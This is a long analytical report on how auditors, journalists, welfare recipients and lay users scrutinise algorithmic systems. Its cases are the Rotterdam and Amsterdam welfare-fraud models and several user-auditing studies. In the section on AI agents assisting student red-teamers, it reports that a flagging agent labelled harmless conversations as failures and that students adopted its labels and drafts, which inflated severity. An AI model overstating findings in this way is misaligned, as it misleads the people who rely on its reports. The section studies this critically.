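The campaigners needed the county's cooperation to obtain the records and model weights, but after that they relied on the county much less. It had already published long technical reports on the tool, which the auditors could quote and check against the data. Both organisations also receive grants from the MacArthur Foundation, so they had income that the county did not control.

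Reporters could publish without the county's approval, and their sources gave them material outside official channels. Pennsylvania's Right to Know law offers another way to get information. In a request titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Beryl Lipton used it to ask for the original 15 bids to build the system and the county's review notes. The county has also engaged with critics. It invited the author Virginia Eubanks into the agency, and when she published a critical account of the tool, Allegheny County DHS posted a reply correcting what it considered errors.

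The parents had none of these advantages at the start. Many families do not know that the tool exists, and they have no procedure for contesting a score. The Hackneys' position became stronger only when lawyers took up their case, first with a complaint to the Justice Department and then in court. The county can stop sharing data with researchers on its own, but it needs a judge's agreement to have a lawsuit dismissed, which it did not get in March 2026.

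## Public auditors, journalists and welfare recipients examine Dutch fraud models

Allegheny County could largely choose which critics examined how its tool worked, but Rotterdam had less control over who examined its model for selecting welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. A public auditor with a legal mandate reviewed the model in 2021, and reporters used freedom of information law to obtain and test it. Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for new welfare applications and consulted welfare recipients before using it.

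Welfare fraud detection was already a sensitive subject in the Netherlands because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare-benefit fraud. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. The scandal is the background to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

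### What Rotterdam's public auditors found

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of having broken the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some only had to show documents, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

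A Dutch city's court of audit (*rekenkamer*) examines the work of the city's executive and reports to the elected council. Rekenkamer Rotterdam criticised the city in its April 2021 report, *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), for having no complete list of its algorithms and nobody with overall responsibility for them. The auditors could not trace how the welfare model's developers had made their ethical choices, and claimants could not find out how the model had contributed to an invitation for a review. The auditors also warned that a variable for low literacy could produce biased results. The executive accepted all six recommendations.

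Rotterdam's in-house auditors had been more satisfied. According to a state secretary's answer to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the city said the auditors had found the precautions against bias well thought out, partly because the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. But the reporters later found gender among the inputs, along with about 20 variables related to language. Leaving out nationality achieves little if a model can infer much the same information from how well someone speaks Dutch.

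Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021. Some later accounts credit the journalists. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, is one of these, and it dates the end of the model to 2023. Lighthouse's own account puts the suspension two years before its story, and an article republished by the Pulitzer Center connects the suspension to the public auditors' findings. The city says its tests had also found bias that it could not remove. The auditors and the city's staff therefore seem to deserve more of the credit for stopping the model, while the reporters measured what it had been doing.

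### How the reporters obtained the model

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. It also gave them the list of variables, performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. They received the trained model, the file that calculates scores, only after a long negotiation and the prospect of court action.

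Because of privacy concerns, Rotterdam refused to release the training data, the records of past investigations from which the model had learned. Instead it sent a web file with charts of each variable. Lighthouse Reports explains in its methodology that the reporters inspected the file's source code and found real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes, behind the charts. The city said that "this should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters decided to keep the records until publication, citing European data-protection exemptions for journalism.

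This accident limits the investigation's use as a model for others. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam. Another newsroom with equally good programmers could easily have received only the charts.

### Testing people who differ in one trait

The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions about a person. It drew on 315 variables, among them age, past relationships and caseworkers' comments on appearance. The software combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The "fraud" it was trained to predict included honest mistakes.

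The reporters' programmers made two kinds of comparison. They first ran the real records through the model and counted how many people in each group landed in the top tenth of scores. Then they made two copies of the whole data set, changed everyone in one copy to a woman and everyone in the other to a man, and left everything else alone. Any difference between the two sets of scores had to come from the gender entry. The résumé experiments on hiring discrimination follow the same logic. In symbols, the model passes this test if

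P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Here d = 1 means a high-risk score, G is the group and C stands for all the other characteristics, which stay the same.

Parenthood shows why both comparisons were useful. In the real records, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the programmers changed every record to that of a parent with one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics common among parents, such as past relationships. With all else equal, being a woman instead of a man made a person 1.25 times as likely to be rated high risk, and speaking Dutch poorly instead of well made a person about 2.2 times as likely.

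The team repeated its tests on artificial records and with other cut-offs, and got mostly similar results. Outside experts, including Alexandra Chouldechova, reviewed the design. But the reporters had no record of who had broken the rules, so they could not calculate false positive rates as ProPublica did for COMPAS. If one group breaks the rules more often, even an accurate model will give it higher scores. Lighthouse acknowledges this, and adds that recorded violations also depend on whom the city chose to investigate.

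The training data did not represent the city's claimants well. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of claimants whom the city had checked at random. Age was the model's most influential variable, but the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined its performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That sounds slightly too harsh. If random checks find a problem in 21 of 100 people, a 50% improvement would raise that to about 31, but more than two-thirds of the people investigated would still have done nothing wrong.

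### What the interviews added

The model had 315 variables, too many to test every combination. So the reporters constructed typical claimants from the single-variable results and interviews with more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations. A single mother with money problems was almost three times as likely to be flagged as a man with the opposite traits. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

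These figures are the most striking in the investigation and the easiest to misread. The team deliberately combined traits it knew would raise the score, so the fivefold gap is between two extremes. Some of the invented people may also have combinations of traits that rarely occur. The interviews gave the team a reason to test these combinations but could not show how common they were.

The local publication Vers Beton helped find people whom the model had flagged. Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, described how repeated investigations had damaged her health, although they had shown that she had done nothing wrong. The work divided roughly like this:

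| Step | Reporters and lawyers | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Requests, appeals, threat of court action | Inspecting the files, finding the hidden records |
| Choosing comparisons | Interviews, equal-treatment law | Finding the most influential variables |
| Scoring | | Altering records and running the model |
| Checking | Obtaining the city's response | Artificial data, other cut-offs |
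| Publishing | Tracing claimants, explaining the results | An interactive copy of the model |

Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have found the biases before using the model by examining its categories in the light of Dutch welfare history. The court of audit's warning about literacy supports their argument. Historical knowledge suggests what to test, but someone still has to run the test. Reading a list of variables would not have revealed that parenthood had little effect by itself, or that Turkish speakers were under-represented among those with high scores.

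Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said it had changed the model's variables four times before giving up. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, though it noted that some Dutch-born residents also read poorly. It said the model was meant to find changes in people's circumstances before they received too much or too little money for too long. The reporters found a bias test in the city's code that officials admitted they had never used. The city may have relied on other tests, but the unused one casts some doubt on its account of careful checking.

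When the public auditors returned to the subject in 2024, they were milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI deel 2*, but they counted more than 60 potentially risky algorithms and called internal oversight weak. The city had also not kept its promise to involve residents in developing algorithms.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam started designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening of welfare applications. Without the model, a caseworker reads each new application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

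The designers took many precautions. They chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, limited it to 15 characteristics, and excluded gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of privacy, human rights and ethics. One employee was to confirm each flag, another to investigate, and a third to make the decision. The city also relied on a list of basic requirements from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which had tested other government software against the list in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

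The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, which had a €35,000 contract, all approved the project. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city also consulted, saw that the model could learn investigators' prejudices from the 3,400 past investigations used to train it.

Amsterdam also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

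| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those who should not be (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, compared with 1.7 times on the false positive rate. The second gap is wider because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate. The city's choice was defensible, but it made the disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants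 with sound applications look smaller.

The engineers tested this version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The engineers also measured the bias of the existing process, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

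To correct the model, the engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more. They did the reverse among people whose applications had been sound. This nearly eliminated the gap in wrong flags by nationality, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the city had not checked the results for parents.

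### The Participation Council says no

Some of the people the city consulted objected. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other outsiders, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. After two more meetings, the council still wanted the city to abandon the project, and it said so in a letter in March 2022 and stopped taking part.

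Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because "there was too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. He may have been right that no design would have satisfied its members, but they contributed more than emotion, since their advice had already changed the design.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, also wrote to officials to object that reweighting might help migrants in general but leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, worse off. The city went ahead and did not tell the elected city council about the pilot until March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

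### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot ran in mid-2023 (April to July according to the city's register, June to August according to Lighthouse). Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications and led to more investigations instead of fewer. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

The bias was also largely the reverse of the first version's. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Lighthouse found that people with children were also at a disadvantage.

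There were probably too many investigations because the cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it could be due to chance, since there were so few applications, but the city could hardly continue on that assumption.

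In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with "enormous bias". De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus the Deloitte contract. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists better accuracy and more equal treatment among its advantages. A reviewer who knows no statistics can see that the entry is out of date by comparing it with the pilot's results.

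The reporters could check the city's figures because Amsterdam gave them its code and documents soon after they asked. The city could not legally hand over applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, and it returned only totals. Lighthouse suggests that other investigations could use this arrangement. But it requires trust, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it repeated parts of its analysis.

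### Errors, and whether to score claimants at all

Some of the critics' objections, such as Ghebreab's concern about past prejudice and de Zwart's about migrant women, were about mistakes that engineers can investigate, at least up to a point. Each division of the applicants leaves fewer people to count, so a pilot of 1,600 applications would provide little evidence about migrant women in one postcode.

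The Participation Council's main objection would remain even if the model had passed every test. In its letter, the council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use past data to judge people's future behaviour. A trade union and a civil-rights group made a similar argument in Rotterdam. Days after the court of audit's report, FNV en Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop profiling claimants until it was clear whether profiling could be lawful, and to help them with their paperwork instead.

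The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Smart Check searched for incorrect applications of all kinds, and most mistakes are not fraud. The law also leaves the matter open. In 2020 a Dutch court banned SyRI, a fraud-detection system, as disproportionate and not transparent enough, but according to the state secretary's answers to parliament, the judges did not reject using algorithms against fraud as such.

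Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, gave a stronger reply. When the city abandoned the model, it returned to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Berkers called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", which he said had its own biases. The city has promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet did not dispute the point and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. Her position is consistent if the aim is fewer and less hostile checks, but ending the pilot did not achieve that. The city says it already tries to avoid punishing honest mistakes and that national law requires municipalities to be strict.

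Better safeguards may not win over people who object to scoring itself. A study of benefit recipients, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, found that a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust in AI only slightly.

Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of Amsterdam's city council, thought that elected politicians should have decided what kind of profiling was justified before officials spent years building a model. The city's court of audit made a similar recommendation in a 2023 report on algorithms in general. The court wanted the executive to decide for itself whether an algorithm was fair, and to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that it was unbiased. Gemeente Amsterdam accepted this advice in its *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) in October, a month before the pilot officially ended.

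### How other journalists can learn the methods

Lighthouse Reports publishes much of what another newsroom would need to repeat its work. Its public code collection includes scripts for partner newsrooms and a repository for a workshop on the Rotterdam series. The Rotterdam methodology explains which files to request, two definitions of fairness, how to alter one trait at a time, and what the results cannot prove. A reporter who can't program could learn from it what to ask for and how to question a colleague's analysis, but would still need someone to run the model.

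Some investigations need much less programming. For Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, journalists examined a simple Dutch scorecard that rated claimants' risk of fraud. They spent four months on information requests, read officials' emails, tracked down the original developers and interviewed a claimant who had probably received a high score. This ordinary reporting was enough to establish that several municipalities still used software with the same formula after the scorecard's official withdrawal in 2020.

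Learning the methods also takes time and money. The tests on Smart Check alone took eight months. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds more than 170 reporting projects a year, lists the investigation among them as *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025).

### Statute, information law and the right to advise

The courts of audit had the most secure position. Their power to investigate comes from the national Municipalities Act, and the rules for Amsterdam's court, the Gemeenteblad's *Gemeenschappelijke regeling Rekenkamer Amsterdam-Zaanstad* (2024), refer to that act. The rules of one joint municipal court, published in the Staatscourant (2015), let the executive comment on a draft but let the auditors decide when and how to publish. In Rotterdam, the elected council is supposed to deal with each report within three months. That deadline is not strict, since Gemeente Rotterdam's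 *Rapport Rekenkamer Rotterdam "Huizen in de regio"* (2024) put a housing report before the council more than six months after the report was published.

A court of audit can recommend changes but depends on others to make them. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) praised Utrecht for registering all 45 of its high-impact algorithms, but criticised the quality of the information registered. The city had not explained how it decides which algorithms count as high-impact, so residents could not tell what it had left out.

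Reporters could publish without a city's permission, and freedom of information law let them appeal when officials refused a request. The law did not entitle them to personal records, so they depended on a mistake in Rotterdam and on cooperation in Amsterdam. It applies to public bodies, so journalists who want data from online platforms have to rely on other rules.

The Participation Council could advise Amsterdam but had no veto. It could persuade the city to remove age from the model, but it could not prevent the pilot. The city continued with Smart Check for more than a year after the council's members stopped taking part. The project ended when an alderman who answered to the elected council decided he could not defend its results.

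## Experiments in which ordinary users audit AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure how well user auditors find a model's faults, which nobody measured for the members of Amsterdam's Participation Council. User auditors are ordinary users who test an AI system for harmful behaviour and report what they find. In these experiments, researchers give people without specialist training a system, or a description of one, and examine what they notice. Participants have generally been better at noticing problems than at measuring them. Few of the experiments can show whether specialists would have done better.

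Companies and researchers were inviting the public to audit AI before most of these experiments. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes several early attempts. In 2021 Twitter held a "bias bounty", a contest in which outsiders looked for bias in the algorithm that cropped users' pictures. IndieLabel, a research tool from 2022, let people who could not program label a small sample of a model's outputs. The software then estimated how each person would have labelled the rest, which showed where that person disagreed with the model. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers tried to make chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies misbehave. These projects showed that people would take part and find faults. They were not designed to compare lay people with specialists on the same task, and visitors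 to a hacker conference are not typical users.

### Recognising who could be harmed

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people from Prolific, an online research panel, to assess descriptions of government AI systems. The researchers wrote 13 scenarios, including software that allocates public housing, looks for fraud in immigration applications and flags struggling students, but they give results for only 12. Each participant assessed up to three scenarios, considering what the system might overlook and how risky a mistake would be, and choosing from a list the groups that the system might harm.

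To score the answers, the researchers listed the groups at risk in each scenario and calculated recall, the share of those groups that people identified. For the housing software, they expected four answers: socioeconomic status, race or ethnicity, disability and parental status. Someone who chose race, disability and veteran status would have a recall of two out of four, or 50%. Their precision, the share of their answers that were right, would be two out of three, or 67%. Precision is needed alongside recall because anyone who chose every available option would have a recall of 100%.

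In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers thought was at risk, but on average they named only 51.6% of these groups. They named race and national origin more than 86% of the time when the researchers expected them, but gender only 50% of the time, age 43% and parental status 29%. The low figure for parental status is worrying because Amsterdam had also failed to check how its model treated parents. Participants also chose some groups, such as veterans, that the researchers had not listed for any scenario.

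The 81.5% figure overstates how well participants did, because some scenarios gave them more chances to be right than others. Every response included an expected group for housing and for vaccine distribution, which each had four acceptable answers. Only 29.6% of responses did for software that evaluates teaching materials, where the one acceptable answer was parental status.

The scoring may also be unfair to participants by counting a reasonable answer as an omission. The researchers expected participants to choose gender in only one scenario, in which software looks for sex differences in the side effects of opioids. Half of the participants did not choose gender as a group the software might harm, perhaps because they thought women would benefit from it.

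Jackson and colleagues also report that participants could tell more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones, although the relationship was statistically clear but weak. Participants' risk ratings rose by 0.14 points for each step on the researchers' five-point severity scale, so the most serious systems were rated only about half a point above the most harmless. Differences between scenarios explained 11% of the variation in ratings, while about another third came from some participants consistently rating risks higher than others did. A small panel's verdict would therefore depend heavily on who was on it.

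The largest disagreement was about the software for evaluating teaching materials. The researchers gave it the lowest possible severity, 1, while participants gave it an average risk rating of 4.0, among the highest. The participants may have misjudged it, or they may have seen a danger that the researchers missed, such as officials using it to standardise what children learn. A basic difficulty with the experiment is that a benchmark written by experts will count such a discovery as a mistake, even though Jackson and colleagues argue that lay people notice harms that experts overlook.

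The study found no clear link between people's risk ratings and their gender, age, income or minority status, and suggests that public audits should prioritize good discussion over demographic representation. This recommendation seems premature because the systems were imaginary, and people who agree on how risky a system is may still notice different harms, as the Hawai'i teachers in *Whose Knowledge Counts?* did.

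The participants were also not quite ordinary users. They had watched a three-minute video about bias in AI, and the researchers removed anyone who answered either of two questions about it incorrectly. Before starting, they saw sample answers from Eric, an invented social worker who helps people with housing and employment problems. Jackson and colleagues concede that this example may have steered people towards thinking about social inequality. The experiment is reasonable evidence that screened volunteers can think sensibly about a description of an AI system, but participants couldn't test the systems, so it doesn't show whether they could find faults in a working one.

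### Finding faults in working systems

For *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) held a two-hour workshop in which 17 teenagers tried to "break" real systems: an image generator, an image search and a search engine's suggestions. Breaking a system meant making it produce something the teenagers considered wrong, objectionable or potentially harmful. All 17 succeeded, and the researchers agreed with all 32 log entries in which a teenager recorded a definite success.

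Some of the discoveries depended on hobbies. A girl who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated picture of a garment were not recognisable stitches, and another who knew a lot about sharks noticed that the generator had drawn the wrong species. Others tried slang and jokes that had only recently spread on social media, expecting the AI to be out of date. No professional team can include an expert on everything, so a large and varied group of users has an advantage here. But a wrongly drawn stitch does little damage, and the number of faults that users find doesn't measure how serious they are.

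### Skills that people learned in minutes

Partway through the workshop, Solyst and colleagues gave a 15-minute lesson on fairness in AI. One of their examples was an image search for "secretary" that returned mostly white women. The teenagers then tried again to break the same three systems. Inputs concerning identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% of the total before the lesson to 48% after it. Harmful bias rose from 35% to 70% of the problems they identified. There was no control group, and the teenagers may partly have been imitating the examples.

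It also made them look less for other things. The share of inputs that checked facts fell from 17% to 5%, and misinformation fell from 40% to 23% of the problems identified. Solyst and colleagues warn that support designed for one type of audit can narrow people's attention. An organisation that hopes users will find something unexpected should probably let them explore before teaching them what to look for.

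The teenagers also quickly learned to compare the results of two similar inputs. One girl used a prototype tool that showed two sets of generated images side by side. She compared "Soccer player" with "Ballet dancer" and got mostly men for the first and mostly women for the second. The reporters who tested Rotterdam's model used the same idea, but with thousands of records. A few images are weaker evidence, because an image generator produces different pictures each time. Still, the tool helped two participants who had not tested for social bias even after the lesson.

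The teenagers wrote better reports with a structured form, which had questions about who could be harmed and why, how severe the harm was, and how the output could improve. The researchers agreed that 19 of the 20 reports described harm, and found the reasoning compelling in 18. However, they had also taught the lesson and designed the form, so they were not fully independent judges.

WeAudit, a system that Wesley Hanwen Deng and colleagues presented in 2025, offers similar help to adults. Users can compare images side by side, study worked examples and see what others have tried. WeAudit also prompts them to draw on their own experience and lets other users discuss and check their findings. Over three weeks, 45 users audited image generators with it, and 10 industry practitioners then judged their reports. According to Park and colleagues, several of whom had worked on WeAudit, users uncovered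 subtle failures that had otherwise gone unnoticed, and practitioners considered the reports useful enough to act on. But its designers evaluated the system only as a whole, so it is unclear which kinds of help contributed to these results.

The tools people use can also affect what they find. Mohammadzadeh (2026), in *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied people looking for gender bias in an image-captioning model. Masking parts of an image let them test which visual details affected the caption, while filtering the text revealed broader differences in the language used for men and women. A company that supplies the tools therefore has some influence over what its volunteers find, even without telling them what to look for.

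### Skills that took longer

In *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues, 2026), people with no expertise in AI found it much harder to decide how to measure a problem than to notice it. In the workshops, 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents examined two applications (University of Glasgow, *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications*, 2026). NHS Scotland uses one, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other is a prototype that analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

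The participants easily identified potential problems, including some the developers did not seem to have considered, but they felt daunted when asked how to measure the effects. Step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures helped. This suggests that lay people can help choose a measure, though whoever selects the examples will also influence the choice. An engineer would still have to explain what each measure leaves out.

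The Glasgow participants also wanted to record both benefits and harms. They disliked having to pass or fail each aspect of a system, and asked for a third option for effects that fit neither category. This request is fair, since a hospital model could help some patients and overlook others. But a health service must eventually decide whether to use the model, and the third option leaves that hard decision to someone else.

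Explaining the cause of a fault may take longer still. Morales-Navarro and three co-authors (2024) ran a two-week workshop in which 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15 built small machine-learning applications and audited one another's. In interviews afterwards, all 13 identified biases and inferred problems in the data or model design. Building a model probably helped them do this. The workshop does not show that two weeks are necessary, but a user who has seen only a system's outputs has much less information about what caused a fault.

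Systematic testing also takes time. In *Learning AI Auditing* (2025), 14 teenagers spent two weeks auditing the model behind Effect House, TikTok's tool for making interactive filters. They chose what to audit, analysed the data and communicated the results. They recorded 1,200 tests in a shared spreadsheet, which is far better evidence of a pattern than a few striking pictures.

Some judgements require knowledge that a general course on auditing cannot supply. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses people whom AI developers ask to rate how harmful texts are. Ratings of the same dangerous request could differ by 100 points depending on its wording. According to the paper, someone who knows little about nuclear reactors or computer security may react to alarming words instead of the actual danger. Jackson and colleagues' participants were similarly inconsistent. Ninety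 per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but almost half also agreed that algorithms should "focus only on their main goals" and not consider them.

People also find it hard to stay suspicious of a system that usually works. In the workshops on search rankings described in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, users readily asked who benefited from a ranking and whom it excluded. But once they trusted one ranking model because it had performed well, they seemed less able to audit it. Professionals can make the same mistake, but a fixed test plan offers some protection because it requires the same checks however good the earlier results were.

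### When AI agents help the auditor

Trust is also a problem when the auditor has an AI assistant. Park and colleagues recruited 71 students from one course at an American university, most of whom had never done red teaming. They were not security specialists, but their backgrounds ranged from business and public policy to computer science, and some knew a good deal about software. The students looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant, each working for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents. One agent suggested tests, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and the third drafted a report. The student made the final decision at each stage.

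With the agents' help, the average rate of successful tests rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success either way. Twelve minutes is very little time, but the result suggests that companies may not get reliable findings merely by inviting users to look.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the students judged whether their own tests had succeeded. They may have run better tests, or they may have been more likely to see a failure once an agent had pointed to one. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI help.

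The agents may have influenced the students' judgement. The flagging agent reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted tests, and in 264 of those the student recorded the same type of failure. Students rated 43% of the assisted tests as high or critical severity, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones. Some complained that the agent flagged harmless conversations. Yet the students counted only 51 of the assisted tests as successful, so they cannot have accepted every flag as proof of a real failure. They may have kept many of the agent's labels because changing them took effort and seemed unimportant.

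Students were even less critical of the draft reports. Of the 160 reports for which an agent's draft was available, they submitted 150 with the draft unchanged. The median length rose from 16 words to 52, which a manager could easily mistake for greater care. One student said that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". A company that collects such reports may believe it is getting users' views when its own software produced most of the content.

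Suggestions for tests seem to have been more useful, probably because students still had to decide what to do with them. Twenty-four students said the suggestions helped them think of tests they might not have imagined, though six students said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. Tests that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often when the agents were available (12.9%) than when they were not (4.4%). The students may have learned from the suggestions, although the flagging agent could also have affected this comparison.

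The agents broadened what each student tried but added no new type of test or failure to what the class covered as a whole. An organisation with only a few user auditors might therefore gain more from such an assistant than one with hundreds. If everyone used the same assistant, a large group could lose some of the variety that made it worth recruiting.

### Comparing lay people with specialists

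Most of these researchers did not give specialists the same task, so they had to judge their participants in other ways.

| Study | Participants | Basis for judging them |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | 110 panel members | The researchers' lists of groups and severity ratings |
| WeAudit | 45 users | The opinions of 10 practitioners who read the reports |
| Park and colleagues | 71 students | The same students' results without AI help |
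| Solyst and colleagues | 17 teenagers | Their inputs before and after a lesson; the researchers' view of their reports |
| University of Glasgow workshops | 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents | The researchers' observations |
| *Learning AI Auditing* | 14 teenagers | The researchers' own analysis |

*Learning AI Auditing* comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers compared the teenagers' audit with their own analysis and found similar conclusions, although the counts differed slightly. The teenagers also examined age bias, which is uncommon in professional audits. These results are encouraging, but there were only 14 teenagers, and they had spent two weeks learning from the same researchers.

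These experiments indicate that, with preparation and suitable tools, people without specialist training can find problems that specialists accept as real. They do not show what share of a system's faults such people would miss, or how often specialists would have missed the faults that they found. The rate of false alarms is also uncertain, because the agreement on 19 of 20 reports concerned images in which bias was easy to see, and no independent judge assessed the reports.

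A better experiment would give lay people and specialists the same working system for the same amount of time. The organisers could plant some known faults, leave room for unexpected ones, and have judges assess the reports without knowing who wrote them. They would also need to recruit people who are less confident with computers. Most of the teenagers in Solyst and colleagues' study had some computing experience, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that an online panel leaves out people without internet access. Those people may depend on the benefits, housing and health services that use high-impact systems.

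Users may be worth involving even if specialists find clearly more faults. If ten users found half as many faults as ten engineers, but mostly different ones, an organisation would have good reason to employ both. The overlap between their findings matters as much as the totals, but none of these experiments measured it.

### Pay, distress and what happens to the reports

Solyst and colleagues paid the teenagers $10 an hour but leave open whether young people should be paid for auditing in general. They treat education as one possible benefit to participants. That may be fair in a school workshop, but it is less convincing if a company saves money by having users test its product. Unpaid auditing would also tend to exclude people who cannot spare the time.

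Auditing can be unpleasant as well. Solyst and colleagues told the teenagers not to enter anything unsuitable for school, but ordinary inputs still produced uncomfortable results. One girl typed "why is my" into a search engine and got a suggestion about a wife yelling at her husband. While exploring freely, the teenagers laughed and showed one another what they had found. With the reporting tool, they worked more individually and most often recorded feeling surprise and disgust. The difference may be partly because all of the reports made with the tool concerned identity. An AI agent could write harmful requests so that people don't have to, but somebody would still have to read the answers.

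The experiments provide little evidence that user audits lead to repairs. Jackson and colleagues used imaginary systems, so there was nothing to repair, and they recommend that future researchers track whether audits affect real decisions. The teenagers in Solyst and colleagues' study submitted their reports to a research prototype rather than to the companies whose systems they had tested. The practitioners who read WeAudit's reports only expressed interest in using them.

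Park and colleagues asked four industry practitioners what they would need before acting on the students' findings. In addition to a list of failures, the practitioners wanted to know how thoroughly the students had tested the system and whether a test that exposed a failure could be repeated after a repair. They also had doubts about the AI agents that had helped the students, and one remarked that "our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents". A user's report is therefore more likely to be useful if it preserves the exact inputs and outputs and shows which words came from the user. A well-designed form can record most of this automatically.

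Developers also tend to consult a narrow range of people. In the survey behind *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 58% of respondents had involved typical end users. Only 11% had involved people who were affected by the system but didn't use it, although 32% said their system affected such people. Welfare claimants and families under investigation belong to this group, because officials use the software that affects them. The most common ways of involving outsiders were prototype and usability tests, which are better suited to adjusting a product than to questioning whether to build it.

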